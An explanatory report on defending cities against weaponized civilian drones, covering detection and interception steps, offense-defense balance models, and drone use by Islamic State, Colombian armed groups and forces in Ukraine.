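# Domestic Defense Against Weaponized Civilian Drones and Autonomous Devices

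## What civilian drones are and how they are stopped

A drone is a machine that moves under remote or automatic control with nobody aboard. The familiar civilian kind is a small four-rotor aircraft with a camera, at a price hobbyists can afford. Farmers, builders, power companies and rescue teams use similar machines every day. A few people use them to disrupt airports, smuggle goods to prisoners, spy, or plan attacks. Domestic drone defense means finding and stopping those flights inside a country at peace, where most other drones are flying lawfully and people live and work underneath.

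Ordinary site security is designed for intruders who arrive on the ground. *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (US Congressional Research Service, 2026) repeats a warning that drones "can fly past bollards, checkpoints, and other security mechanisms." Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, found that the number of violent plots involving drones had risen sharply over five years. Governments have responded with counter-drone systems (C-UAS in official texts), which detect, track, identify or stop drones. In August 2025 the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to supply them. Its director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, told CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's terrorism research center, that such equipment "won't save you" and is the last line of defense.

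### The machine and its controls

The airframe carries motors, rotors and a battery. A flight computer reads small sensors for tilt, acceleration, air pressure and compass heading, and adjusts the rotors to hold the aircraft level. A satellite navigation receiver supplies the position, which lets the drone hover or fly home by itself. The control link is the radio connection that carries the pilot's commands up and the video back. The payload is whatever the drone carries for the pilot's purpose. On most consumer drones that is only the camera, though a farmer may attach a sprayer and a delivery company a parcel. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) reviews each of these components and finds weaknesses in all of them. These weaknesses are a concern for lawful operators but occasionally useful to defenders.

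The official term for a drone is "unmanned aircraft system," or UAS, because the aircraft is only one part of it. *Countering Threats from Unmanned Aerial Systems (C-UAS)* (2020), guidance from the British counter-terrorism police unit NaCTSO that newer advice has since replaced, lists three components: the aircraft, the control station on the ground, and the two-way link between them. A defender who cannot reach the aircraft may still be able to reach the link or the person holding the controller.

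Defenders have little time to stop a drone. Small drones typically fly at 100 to 500 feet and 20 to 45 miles per hour, with a range of one to ten miles and a flight time of 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article on the handbook that Ross's task force published in July 2026.

Pilots steer these drones by radio, over the mobile phone network or through a fiber-optic cable, and radio is the most common. The radio signal carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, and defenders can detect it or jam it, which means blocking it with radio noise. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, a short public guide, reports that cellular and fiber links are becoming more common.

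A fiber-optic drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries its commands and video. Because the drone has no radio control link, there is no control signal for a radio receiver to detect or a jammer to block. Paterson and Khalil report that Russia was the first to deploy such drones, using them in the war in Ukraine to get around jamming.

An autonomously guided drone navigates or tracks a target using its onboard systems, without a continuous control link. Many lawful operators use a basic form of this, in which the drone follows a list of map points set before takeoff. Recognizing and following an object by camera is newer and much harder. Paterson and Khalil judge that developing such software takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and a place to test it. They expect domestic extremists to borrow ideas from Ukraine but to be unable to match what armies use there.

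The task force defines a drone as any system that operates without a person physically aboard, whether in the air, on the ground, on or under water, or in space. It finds that all such systems share an architecture of propulsion, power, controller, communications and payload. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) likewise covers drones "in the air, at sea or on land." Wheeled delivery robots, remotely driven vehicles and driverless cars are therefore part of this subject. Aircraft dominate it for now, and every domestic plot that Paterson and Khalil list involved a flying device, which, unlike a ground robot, does not have to get through a gate.

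### Who misuses drones, and for what

The potential attackers are individuals, criminal and extremist groups, and proxies recruited by foreign states. The proxies alarm Ross most. Ross told CTC Sentinel that states use proxies to hide their involvement and control escalation, and that a proxy is useful only if the state gives it some military capability, which a drone provides cheaply. With drones, small groups and even individuals can now watch or strike from a distance in ways that only states once could.

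Their purposes fall into four kinds.

- **Nuisance** is a flight whose harm lies in the drone's presence. The pilot may be a careless hobbyist near a runway, a protester, or someone who wants the runway closed.
- **Smuggling** is the delivery of forbidden cargo to a person who wants it, such as a prisoner.
- **Spying** is the collection of pictures, signals or other information that the owner of a site wants to keep private.
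- **Attack** is the use of a drone to injure people or destroy things.

The harm occurs at a different point in each case. An attacker needs the drone to reach its target, and a smuggler needs it to reach the drop-off point. A spy may need only a few minutes of video, after which losing the drone hardly matters. Someone who wants to disrupt an event succeeds as soon as the authorities close the airspace, even if they then bring the drone down. The task force makes this point in its handbook, and these differences make it harder to count "successful" defenses.

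The four kinds of misuse can look alike from the ground. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days. The Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could determine what the drones were, who was flying them, or why. One kind of misuse can also help someone prepare for another. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had earlier used a drone to scout his targets.

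### The chain from detection to recovery

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a laboratory that tests counter-drone systems for police and fire services. DHS's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025) divides counter-drone work into four steps: detect, track, identify and mitigate. "Mitigation" is the American legal term for disrupting, seizing, disabling or destroying a drone. Nieberg's *Military publishes handbook* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's quick-reference guide of September 2026 has a similar sequence, in which soldiers sort drones into hostile and friendly before they act. Domestic police mostly encounter drones that are neither, so the domestic sequence needs some steps that the military version leaves implicit. It has seven steps: detect, track, identify, judge intent, decide, stop and recover.

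Each step depends on the ones before it, so a defense can be poor even when its equipment is decent. If each of the seven steps worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). This calculation is only a rough guide because real steps are not independent. One clear camera picture can help with several steps at once, and a patrol that happens to find the pilot can skip most of them.

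Suppose an open-air concert on a summer evening, a police team with counter-drone equipment, and a drone that takes off from a street nearby.

**Detect.** The team must detect the drone before it can take any of the other six steps. Radars pick up echoes from the drone's body, radio receivers pick up its control link, cameras capture its shape or heat, and microphones pick up the sound of its motors. A detection shows only that something is there, and it may be a gull. In DHS trials, one short-range radar located the test drone at least once in 65% of flights, with a median delay of 190 seconds after launch. At the speeds given above, a small drone covers between one and two and a half miles in that time. Obstructions caused much of the delay, and once the radar had a clear view, the median fell to 31 seconds. At the concert, the crowd's radio traffic would also make detection harder. DHS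 engineers measured a rise in background noise inside a stadium during a game that would probably cut a radio sensor's range to about 30% of normal. They therefore survey sites beforehand and advise against placing sensors near strong transmitters.

**Tracking** means recording a series of positions over time for the drone or its controller. The same radar tracked the drone 54% of the time when it had a clear view, and 21% of the time overall. If the drone passes behind a lighting tower and the track breaks, the team knows a drone was there a moment ago but cannot tell officers on the far side of the field where to look.

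**Identify.** The team next has to work out what kind of drone it is and, if possible, the exact model. The DHS radar got the classification right in fewer than one case in six. Combining sensors helps, especially with a "dark" drone, which flies autonomously or uses a radio protocol the equipment does not recognize. Microphones or radar may still find it and point a camera at it. At the concert, the team might mistake the intruder for the promoter's own camera drone, or just as easily mistake the camera drone for an intruder.

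Guards who spot a drone have to judge its operator's intent. Most drone flights near sensitive sites are probably harmless, according to *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA asks guards to check the flight pattern, anything the drone is visibly carrying, and whether it broadcasts Remote ID, the required signal that gives a drone's identity and position. If guards conclude that the flight is harmless, they log it. If it is suspicious but the signs are thin, they record it and keep watching. If they suspect a crime, they call the police. This is sensible advice for a refinery that sees the same drone regularly. It is much harder to follow at a concert, where the UK's National Counter Terrorism Security Office (NaCTSO) warned that there is likely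 to be very little time to work out what the operator wants. Mistaking an attacker for a lost hobbyist is as complete a failure as not detecting the drone.

**Decide.** Someone with the authority to act must decide whether to do so. Under the US federal rule of July 2026, trained state and local officers must first find, considering all the circumstances, that there is a credible threat, and their response must be proportionate to it. If the only person who can give the order is on another call, the drone may arrive before they can give it. *The Pentagon says drones are not a 'silver bullet'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes the task force's handbook as saying that by the time a drone is overhead, the most important decisions "have already been made or, as it were, missed." One such decision is whether to use denial, which means removing or hiding whatever the drone is there to reach or see. According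 to the handbook, denial is the most overlooked step and often the most effective. For a concert, it might mean a rehearsed plan to pause the show and move people under cover.

Defenders can stop a drone by jamming its control link or satellite navigation, imitating the controller's signals to land it themselves (protocol takeover), hitting or catching it with a net, a projectile or another drone (kinetic interception), or disabling it with a laser or microwave burst. Ross told CTC Sentinel that attacking the radio link works very well against commercial drones but less well against modified ones, so the task force now looks to features every drone needs: a body that sensors can detect, rotors to keep it in the air, and some way to see where it is going. Every method carries risks when used over a crowd. Jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and a drone that loses its rotors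 will fall on the people below.

According to DHS, American state and local responders most often stop a drone by finding the pilot and asking them to land. Ross calls this "removing the archer instead of the arrow" and described a case at a military installation, within a day of the interview, in which a team traced the control station and apprehended the person at it. Finding the pilot avoids wreckage and jamming, and it gives police a suspect. It also takes time, and the DHS engineers caution that a pilot with bad intentions may speed up an attack when officers approach. A drone following a preset route may have no pilot nearby.

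**Recover.** The drone is on the grass behind the stage, but it may still be dangerous. CISA's *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings* tells organizers to have procedures ready for making a downed drone safe and preserving the evidence in it. If its cargo is dangerous, a steward who picks it up could be killed. If a spectator takes it home, investigators may lose their best way of finding the pilot, who could then try again at the next concert.

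## How to tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

International security scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much a defender must spend or do to offset a given effort by an attacker. They developed the idea to explain when states invade each other. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Someone who attacks a stadium with a drone isn't trying to take territory, so domestic defense needs a broader definition. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, tie each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The advantage might therefore depend on the setting, with drones favoring smugglers at a prison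 but defenders at a football match.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) says that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. The claim that drones give attackers the advantage is most plausible in this weaker sense.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The cost-exchange argument compares the price of an attack with the price of stopping it. *Moving Targets* (Hambling, 2025), a survey of the Ukraine war's lessons for counterterrorism, puts the price of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, at perhaps $35,000. A shoulder-launched Stinger missile costs $480,000, and a Patriot interceptor costs millions. Supply also matters, because the United States can make only several hundred Patriots a year, while Russia launches thousands of Shaheds a month. A 2026 opinion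 article in The Cipher Brief makes the same argument using the Iran war, in which the United States reportedly spent billions of dollars on interceptors within days.

This comparison leaves out the value of whatever the missile protects. A Stinger that saves a power station is worth its price, as long as there are enough Stingers left. The argument also applies only if the attacker can keep launching drones. A single quadcopter over a park will not exhaust police supplies, and the usual police response is to find the pilot, which takes some officers' time. For domestic defense, cost per engagement is probably the least useful of the three measures.

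The cost of covering every possible target depends on the size of the territory, whether or not anyone attacks. Paterson and Khalil call this problem "target proliferation." Equipment against small drones is cheap compared with other air defenses, but each system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring. Even large armies have this problem. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian strikes far behind the front forced Russia to overhaul its air defenses, and that Russia's defense minister promised a nationwide layered system by November.

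The remaining measure is the chance that a given attack succeeds. By the end of 2024, jamming was stopping more than 70% of the radio-controlled first-person-view drones (fast models flown through video goggles) in Ukraine, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. At that rate, a single drone would have less than a 30% chance of reaching its target. If an attacker sent ten, each with an independent 30% chance, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one arrived.

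These measures can conflict, since a defender can stop nearly every drone and still lose on cost. Hambling reports that Ukraine at one point intercepted over 90% of Shaheds. If one in ten gets through, each arrival costs the attacker about $350,000, which is still less than one Stinger. Similarly, Plichta (2025) found in *Precise mass in action* that Ukraine's long-range drones imposed severe costs on Russia even though they were vulnerable to air defense.

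### Guarding a city and guarding ten venues

Coverage is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose a city of 780 square kilometers, about the land area of New York, and assume the following:

- Each sensor detects every drone within 2 km and none beyond.
- No building blocks its view.
- One person watches each sensor.

A sensor with a 2 km radius covers about 12.6 square km (π × 2²), so a city of 780 square km needs a minimum of about 62 sensors. The actual number is higher because the circles must overlap to avoid gaps. In the most efficient pattern, a honeycomb, each sensor contributes about 10.4 square km, so the city needs about 75, plus a few more for its irregular edges. Ten well-separated venues need ten sensors, which together cover 16% of the city.

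The difference in labor is larger. Watching 62 sensors around the clock takes 1,488 staff hours a day, while watching ten venues for six hours each takes 60 staff hours on an event day.

The minimum number of sensors depends heavily on the assumed range, because the area each sensor covers grows with the square of its range. Sensors that reached 4 km would lower the minimum from 62 to 16. If the drop to 30% of normal range in the DHS stadium measurements applied across the city, the minimum would rise to about 690. These sensors would only detect drones. At the typical speeds given earlier, a small drone crosses 2 km in roughly 100 to 225 seconds, so a venue's team would have only that long for the remaining steps.

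Most cities would sensibly choose the ten venues, but an attacker blocked at one target may choose another, a problem called displacement. Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of harm at a full stadium and 20 at a street market, and that attacks on unguarded places succeed 80% of the time. The expected harm is then 80 at the stadium and 16 at the market, so an attacker who wants to do the most harm chooses the stadium. A defense that cuts the chance of success there to 20% reduces the expected harm to 20. If the city then improves the defense until the chance is 10%, the expected harm at the stadium falls to 10 and the attacker moves to the market, so the improvement reduces the expected harm by only 4, from 20 to 16.

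The guards are still useful despite displacement, because they cut the worst case from 80 to 16. But displacement limits how much protection is worth buying at one site while others have none.

The standard historical example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany avoided it by attacking through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources, because France could have built a longer wall. It is much less clear how often drone attackers look for a less defended target. Some have only one target in mind. Hambling mentions a man who used a drone in 2019 to drop homemade bombs on his former girlfriend's house, and security elsewhere would not have affected his choice. A smuggler also has to reach the prison where the customer is.

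### What changes when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as their investments grow. Older definitions treat the balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect from investing A against a defender's investment D. An analyst can use it to find the spending ratio needed for a given level of success, or the level of success that a given ratio produces. Either result can change as D grows.

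In their model of a ground invasion, for example, a front has ten points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces but can fit no more than one unit at each point. Each unit of defense at a point cancels two units of attack there.

| Units on each side | Defense at each point | Attack that breaks through |
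|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

More spending helps the attacker at first, because the attacker can exploit more gaps. Later it helps the defender, who eventually has no gaps left. Down the table, the amount of the attack that breaks through rises and then falls, although the share that breaks through falls throughout. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive, and also find it in a model of software flaws where attacker and defender search the same finite list of bugs.

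Offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling), in which growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later, occurs whenever a fully defended point is nearly safe, the defender can afford to defend every point fully, some points are exposed until it does, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting and the defender fires one at each missile, then on average one missile in ten gets through, whether the attacker fires ten or a thousand. If both sides buy more, more missiles get through, and interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a solid wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They call OD-scaling in that case "plausible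 but far from certain."

The argument is about a swarm attacking a military target such as a warship, and it applies only partly to a city at peace. A city's defenses certainly have gaps. Even a fully defended point is still far from safe, judging by how often the radar in the DHS trials missed the test drone. Defending every point would take the 75 sensors in the example above, plus people able and permitted to act on what the sensors detect. The condition about failing everywhere holds for an attacker who wants to injure people, but not for one who only wants an airport closed.

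Another difference is that the table assumes both sides grow together, whereas a city faces an attacker who stays small. This makes the early part of the curve matter more. If the attacker has one unit and the defender keeps adding units, the attack fails completely only when the defender has five, but every increase before then reduces what gets through. A government can therefore expect steady but incomplete returns from spending more, and should not wait for a threshold at which the problem goes away.

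### Hiding and finding

Those who think attackers have the advantage argue that drones are small, low and slow enough to evade radar, and cheap enough to launch in numbers that overwhelm any system that does detect them. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that challenges the old principle of concentrating force.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) disputes both claims. It argues that since the 1960s, better sensors and missiles have made air warfare so lethal that each side must hide from the other while trying to find it, and that drones are now part of this contest but have not ended it. If they had, we would expect drones to suffer few losses, strike freely over defended ground, or destroy air defenses systematically. Calcara and colleagues examined the wars in Libya, Syria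 and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones worked well when skilled crews used them alongside jamming, artillery and other aircraft. Azerbaijan had that support in 2020, much of it from Turkey. If drones gave poor states a substitute for an air force, Armenia, the weaker side, should have relied on them. Instead, it had a modest fleet and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort.

A footnote limits this conclusion to drones that weigh more than 600 kg, hundreds of times as much as a hobby quadcopter. The claim in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) is also about large aircraft, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2, so neither article is evidence about a quadcopter over a concert.

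Drones do not inherently favor the attacker. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that the effects of small drones in Ukraine were mostly local and that neither side gained a decisive edge, partly because each kept adapting to the other. *The drone revolution?* argues that dividing analysts into believers and skeptics is too rigid. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could strengthen Taiwan, the defender in any invasion, provided it can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

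The contest between hiding and finding seems to carry over to cities, although attackers can hide more easily there and defenders can search more openly. Calcara and colleagues point out that an aircraft stands out against an empty sky, and that a radar reveals its own position when it transmits. Over a city the sky is cluttered. Stein and Ball (2025), in *Managing the Unmanned Threat to the Homeland*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, count over one million lawfully registered drones in the United States, and an intruder can pass for one of them. But police can usually leave a radar running without fear that somebody will bomb it.

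### Limits on defenders and bottlenecks for attackers

An army in the field may treat an unknown drone as hostile and accept some mistakes. Hambling reports that jamming brings down over half of the first-person-view drones in Ukraine, and that many of these losses are friendly fire. A city cannot accept that many mistakes, because the drone it brings down may be inspecting a bridge or looking for a missing child. Federal Aviation Administration records reviewed by Stein and Ball show nearly 400 drone incidents around airports every quarter, most of them caused by hobbyists. If one of the nearly 1,600 incidents in a year were an attack, officers who treated every report as an attack would be wrong about all the others.

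The law also limits defenders. Paterson and Khalil note that Australia prohibits possessing or using a jammer except under narrow exemptions. Police are also less ready, since they do not expect an attack every day. Stein and Ball found that people often did not know whom to call about a drone, and that authorities often closed cases as soon as they opened them. Fixing these problems would presumably be cheaper than improving sensors.

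Domestic attackers face obstacles that soldiers do not. Soldiers get munitions from factories and train in the open, and their army can lose nine drones in ten and continue. A plotter may have only one drone and has to acquire the skill and materials in secret, and each purchase, test flight or accomplice could expose the plot. According to Hambling, munitions tend to be the hardest part of an operation, and skilled bomb makers are usually scarcer than drone pilots. In a hypothetical case, a plotter with an even chance of getting past each of four hurdles (skill, materials, secrecy and the defenses on the day) would succeed about one time in sixteen. Any estimate of the balance between attackers and defenders should therefore include arrests made before the flight.

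Researchers disagree about how long these bottlenecks will last. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) describes terrorist drone use as long plateaus broken by bursts of change. Most groups stayed near the 2015 to 2017 level for years afterward, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect innovations from Ukraine to set off the next burst. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) finds that lone attackers and small cells are attempting drone attacks more often as technical barriers fall, though commercial drones still carry only small payloads and much of their effect is psychological. Hambling warns that a drone can do harm without explosives, which would spare attackers the hardest obstacle but make the attack smaller.

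Felbab-Brown, a scholar of armed groups, expects AI and 3D printing to let these groups make more of what they need at home, with fewer people and shorter supply chains. Her remarks appeared in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, summarized by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. Needing fewer suppliers and helpers could also make a plot easier to keep secret, since fewer people would be in a position to call the police.

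## Armed consumer drones in war, from Islamic State to Ukraine

Islamic State was the first armed group to use consumer drones as weapons on a large scale, which required suppliers, workshops and a bureaucracy. From 2014 the group ruled large parts of Syria and Iraq, including the city of Mosul. At first it used drones mainly for scouting. According to Paterson and Khalil, it used them to watch Tabqa, a major Syrian air base, before capturing the base in 2014. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the group's first killing by drone to October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone exploded while two Kurdish soldiers were examining the aircraft. In January 2017 the group released a video of drones dropping small munitions on its enemies.

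### A drone program with paperwork

The best evidence of how the program worked is a set of 21 documents that the researcher Vera Mironova obtained in Mosul while embedded with an Iraqi military unit. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) at West Point analyzed them in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents*. Most are equipment lists, purchase requests and receipts from about 2015. Two are reports that pilots filled in after flights.

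Islamic State's drone pilots used a four-page form to record the type of mission, who took part, where they flew, which equipment they had checked and whether the flight had succeeded. Two of the six mission types on the form involved weapons. The two completed forms are for training flights, but the printed options mean that the group was planning armed attacks by 2015. The drone unit belonged to a brigade under the group's committee for military manufacturing. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked that committee to give the province's own drone operators whatever they needed.

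The collection is too small to show how typical any of this was. Strangely, the purchase requests are for fixed-wing aircraft, not the quadcopters that the group later used for most of its bombing.

Rassler used court records and police statements to trace part of the supply chain, a network that two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran through technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed twelve orders with one company for the same batch of drone parts, worth more than $16,000 in total, for delivery to a Turkish city near Islamic State territory. The sales appear to have been legal, though Rassler thinks they should have prompted questions. Investigators believe these early purchases were for a project to counter the coalition's drones, and that the network began buying complete consumer drones later.

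Conflict Armament Research, an organization that traces weapons, followed nine drones found on the battlefield back to seven retailers in five countries. None of those retailers appear in the court records, so Islamic State probably had more than one supply network, and breaking one would not have stopped the program.

### What the drones achieved around Mosul

The bombing peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, described a 24-hour period early that year when 70 drones flew, twelve of them overhead at once. He said the Iraqi effort "nearly came to a screeching halt." Coalition jets controlled the sky higher up, but Thomas said the only available response to the drones was small arms fire.

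Military officials believed the drones had killed more than a dozen people, which is few for that number of attacks. Even three months at the lower rate would make 180 attacks, so most probably killed nobody. Injuries were far more common. A surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with wounds from drones. That is hard to reconcile with such a low death toll, and the official figure may leave out many civilians. It also doesn't reflect the drones' other uses, which included helping the group direct its car bombs and mortar fire.

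### Why the program declined

By September 2017, reported drone sightings had fallen to seven for the month. The coalition and its partners had tried several measures by then, and their timing gives some idea of which ones helped.

Police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested members of the brothers' network in December 2015, within days of an American strike that killed Sujan. The first killing came ten months later, so the arrests at most delayed the program. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had programmed no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria by late April 2017. Yet a fighter near Raqqa said in June that drones were still attacking 15 or 16 times a day. The campaign was already fading when police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark arrested Sobuj and others in late September.

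The events of that summer fit the decline better. US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. CENTCOM's *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017) names three specialists killed near Mayadin, Syria, in mid-September, one of them a developer whose workshop the coalition also destroyed. When Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July, the group lost factories, explosives and launch sites.

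The Pentagon also began a $700 million crash program to develop defenses, while Islamic State's files record spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. New defensive equipment may have helped toward the end, but the loss of territory and workshops seems the more likely reason the group's drone attacks ended. Police at home can raid a workshop, and a plotter who has only one may be unable to continue.

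### The practice spreads to Mexico, Hamas and Colombia

Iraqi forces were among the first to copy Islamic State, using their own drones to drop munitions on the group. In October 2017, Mexican authorities arrested four men in Guanajuato who had a rifle and a drone rigged to drop an explosive. The authorities did not disclose the men's affiliation, but Rassler reports that several drug gangs were fighting over the area. Within about a year, the idea had spread from Iraq to people in Mexico who were probably motivated by profit.

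Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, used more than 100 modified commercial drones as one part of its much larger attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Paterson and Khalil. Some struck Israel's surveillance equipment, which left its army with less information about the incursion and slowed its response. Others attacked tanks, infantry, first responders and civilians. Counting only the people the drones killed directly would understate their effect, because they also gave the gunmen on the ground more time. Hamas had Iranian support and years of experience with drones, including copying Israeli ones it had recovered.

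The fullest recent figures come from Colombia, where armed groups funded by cocaine and illegal mining first attacked with drones in 2018. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites the Ideas for Peace Foundation's count of 323 attacks between January and September 2026, up 95% on the same months of 2025. Periódico Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia* (2026) gives a total of 358 by November, about one a day. It also reports that attacks between 7 August, when President Abelardo de la Espriella took office, and 11 November were up 140% on the same period of 2025. De la Espriella calls the attacks retaliation for a security crackdown.

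The country's ombudswoman, Iris Marín, has a lower count of 121 attacks from January to May, with 21 people killed and 145 wounded, according to *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026), the Danish newspaper B.T.'s version of an AFP story. A third of the victims were civilians, although soldiers and police were the main targets. There was about one death for every six attacks, but single attacks can be much worse. On 30 November, drones hit the San Lucas army base, killing three soldiers and wounding at least 12, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Base Drone Attack Kills 3 Soldiers* (2026).

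Colombia's defenses have not kept up. The previous government announced a national anti-drone shield, estimated to cost $1.8 billion, but left office without delivering it. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that armed groups can act immediately because they have no lengthy contracting process.

### What Ukraine changed

The war in Ukraine has made small attack drones an everyday weapon. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) reported in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* that its forces had also stopped more than 43,000 small tactical drones in October. That is about 1,400 a day, compared with the 70 that alarmed Thomas in 2017.

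By late 2024 jamming was stopping most radio-controlled attack drones in Ukraine, so engineers looked for ways to do without the radio link. One answer was to control drones through a fiber-optic cable. Defenders cannot jam the controls of these drones, but they can still detect them by sound, radar or camera, and hit them. The length of the cable also limits the drones' range.

Autonomous guidance is another way around jamming. Paterson and Khalil report that artificial intelligence has made drones better at tracking and striking targets on their own. The difficulty is then that the software has to pick out the right object without a person to correct it. A radio receiver and a jammer would be of little use to police against a fiber-optic or fully autonomous drone.

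Russia attacks Ukraine's cities with larger, long-range drones, and the advantage in this fight has shifted from one side to the other within months. Kossov (2026) reported in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's interception rate had risen from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. The rise was partly due to interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) found in *A war of drones* that Ukraine flew nearly 55% more interceptor missions in March than in February, and that by May these drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian aircraft.

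Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The share that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this.

By late November, Russia's jet Shaheds were getting through more often than its other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reported that Ukraine had stopped 77% of the jets and 91% of the others. About 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got past the defenses. At those rates, Russia must launch about eleven ordinary drones to get one through, but only four or five jets. The jets are therefore the cheaper way to reach a target unless each one costs more than about two and a half times as much as an ordinary drone. This comparison is rough because the figures are the Ukrainian military's own, the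 ordinary drones include decoys, and a drone that escapes interception may still miss.

An interception rate therefore applies only to the mix of drones used in the month it was measured. Equipment that police buy to stop today's consumer drones may work less well in a few years, although domestic attackers have no arms industry to redesign their aircraft within a few months.

In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukrainian forces hid drones in trucks, had them driven deep into Russia and launched them from there, doing significant damage to military installations. Russia's size normally protects bases far from the front, but these drones took off nearby.

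Paterson and Khalil think the operation offers a blueprint for attacks outside war zones. This is partly convincing, because a domestic attacker would not have to get drones into an enemy country, as Ukraine did. But Ukraine had a wartime state to plan the operation and supply the explosives. An extremist cell has no such support, though a proxy working for a foreign government might.

### Whether these methods would work at home

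Terrorists have borrowed tactics from other people's conflicts before. Paterson and Khalil give the example of aircraft hijacking, which Peruvian revolutionaries first used in 1931 and many later groups refined. They argue that tactics are now easier to borrow because drone designs circulate freely and anyone can buy a 3D printer. In their view, printing lowers the cost and skill needed to modify a drone, though it does not make the drone much more capable. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian group that led the overthrow of the Assad government in December 2024, printed drone components in its own facilities.

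In late November 2026, Colombian police seized three printers from what they called a drone and explosives factory in Pasto, a provincial capital. Mendoza said that armed groups had started making drones as importing them legally became harder, and that printers could run in ordinary city homes. If so, import controls will do less to keep drones from these groups than they once might have.

Software may spread the same way. Few extremists could develop autonomous navigation themselves, but they do not have to if it comes with the drone. Paterson and Khalil note that assisted flight also reduces the skill a pilot needs.

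Fighters who return from a war bring practical experience that people can't get from a design file. The Mosul documents list men from Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Bangladesh in Islamic State's drone unit, and any who went home would have taken that experience with them. Paterson and Khalil also found extremists with military backgrounds praising cheap 3D-printed drones online and citing Ukraine and the drug cartels as examples.

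Two analyses gave reasons why Islamic State's drone attacks in Mosul might be hard to repeat elsewhere. *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), by the risk consultancy RANE, argued that the group might not manage abroad what it could do in its own territory, because it had long struggled to carry out foreign attacks. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* (2018) argued that drone attacks would be limited because munitions are hard to get, and that one in the West would probably cause more panic than damage.

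The brothers' own network offers some evidence on this point, though one case proves little. It sent more than $8,000 to a supporter in Maryland for an attack in the United States. He bought no drones with the money before federal agents arrested him in December 2015, even though he had a direct connection to people who were buying drone parts by the batch.

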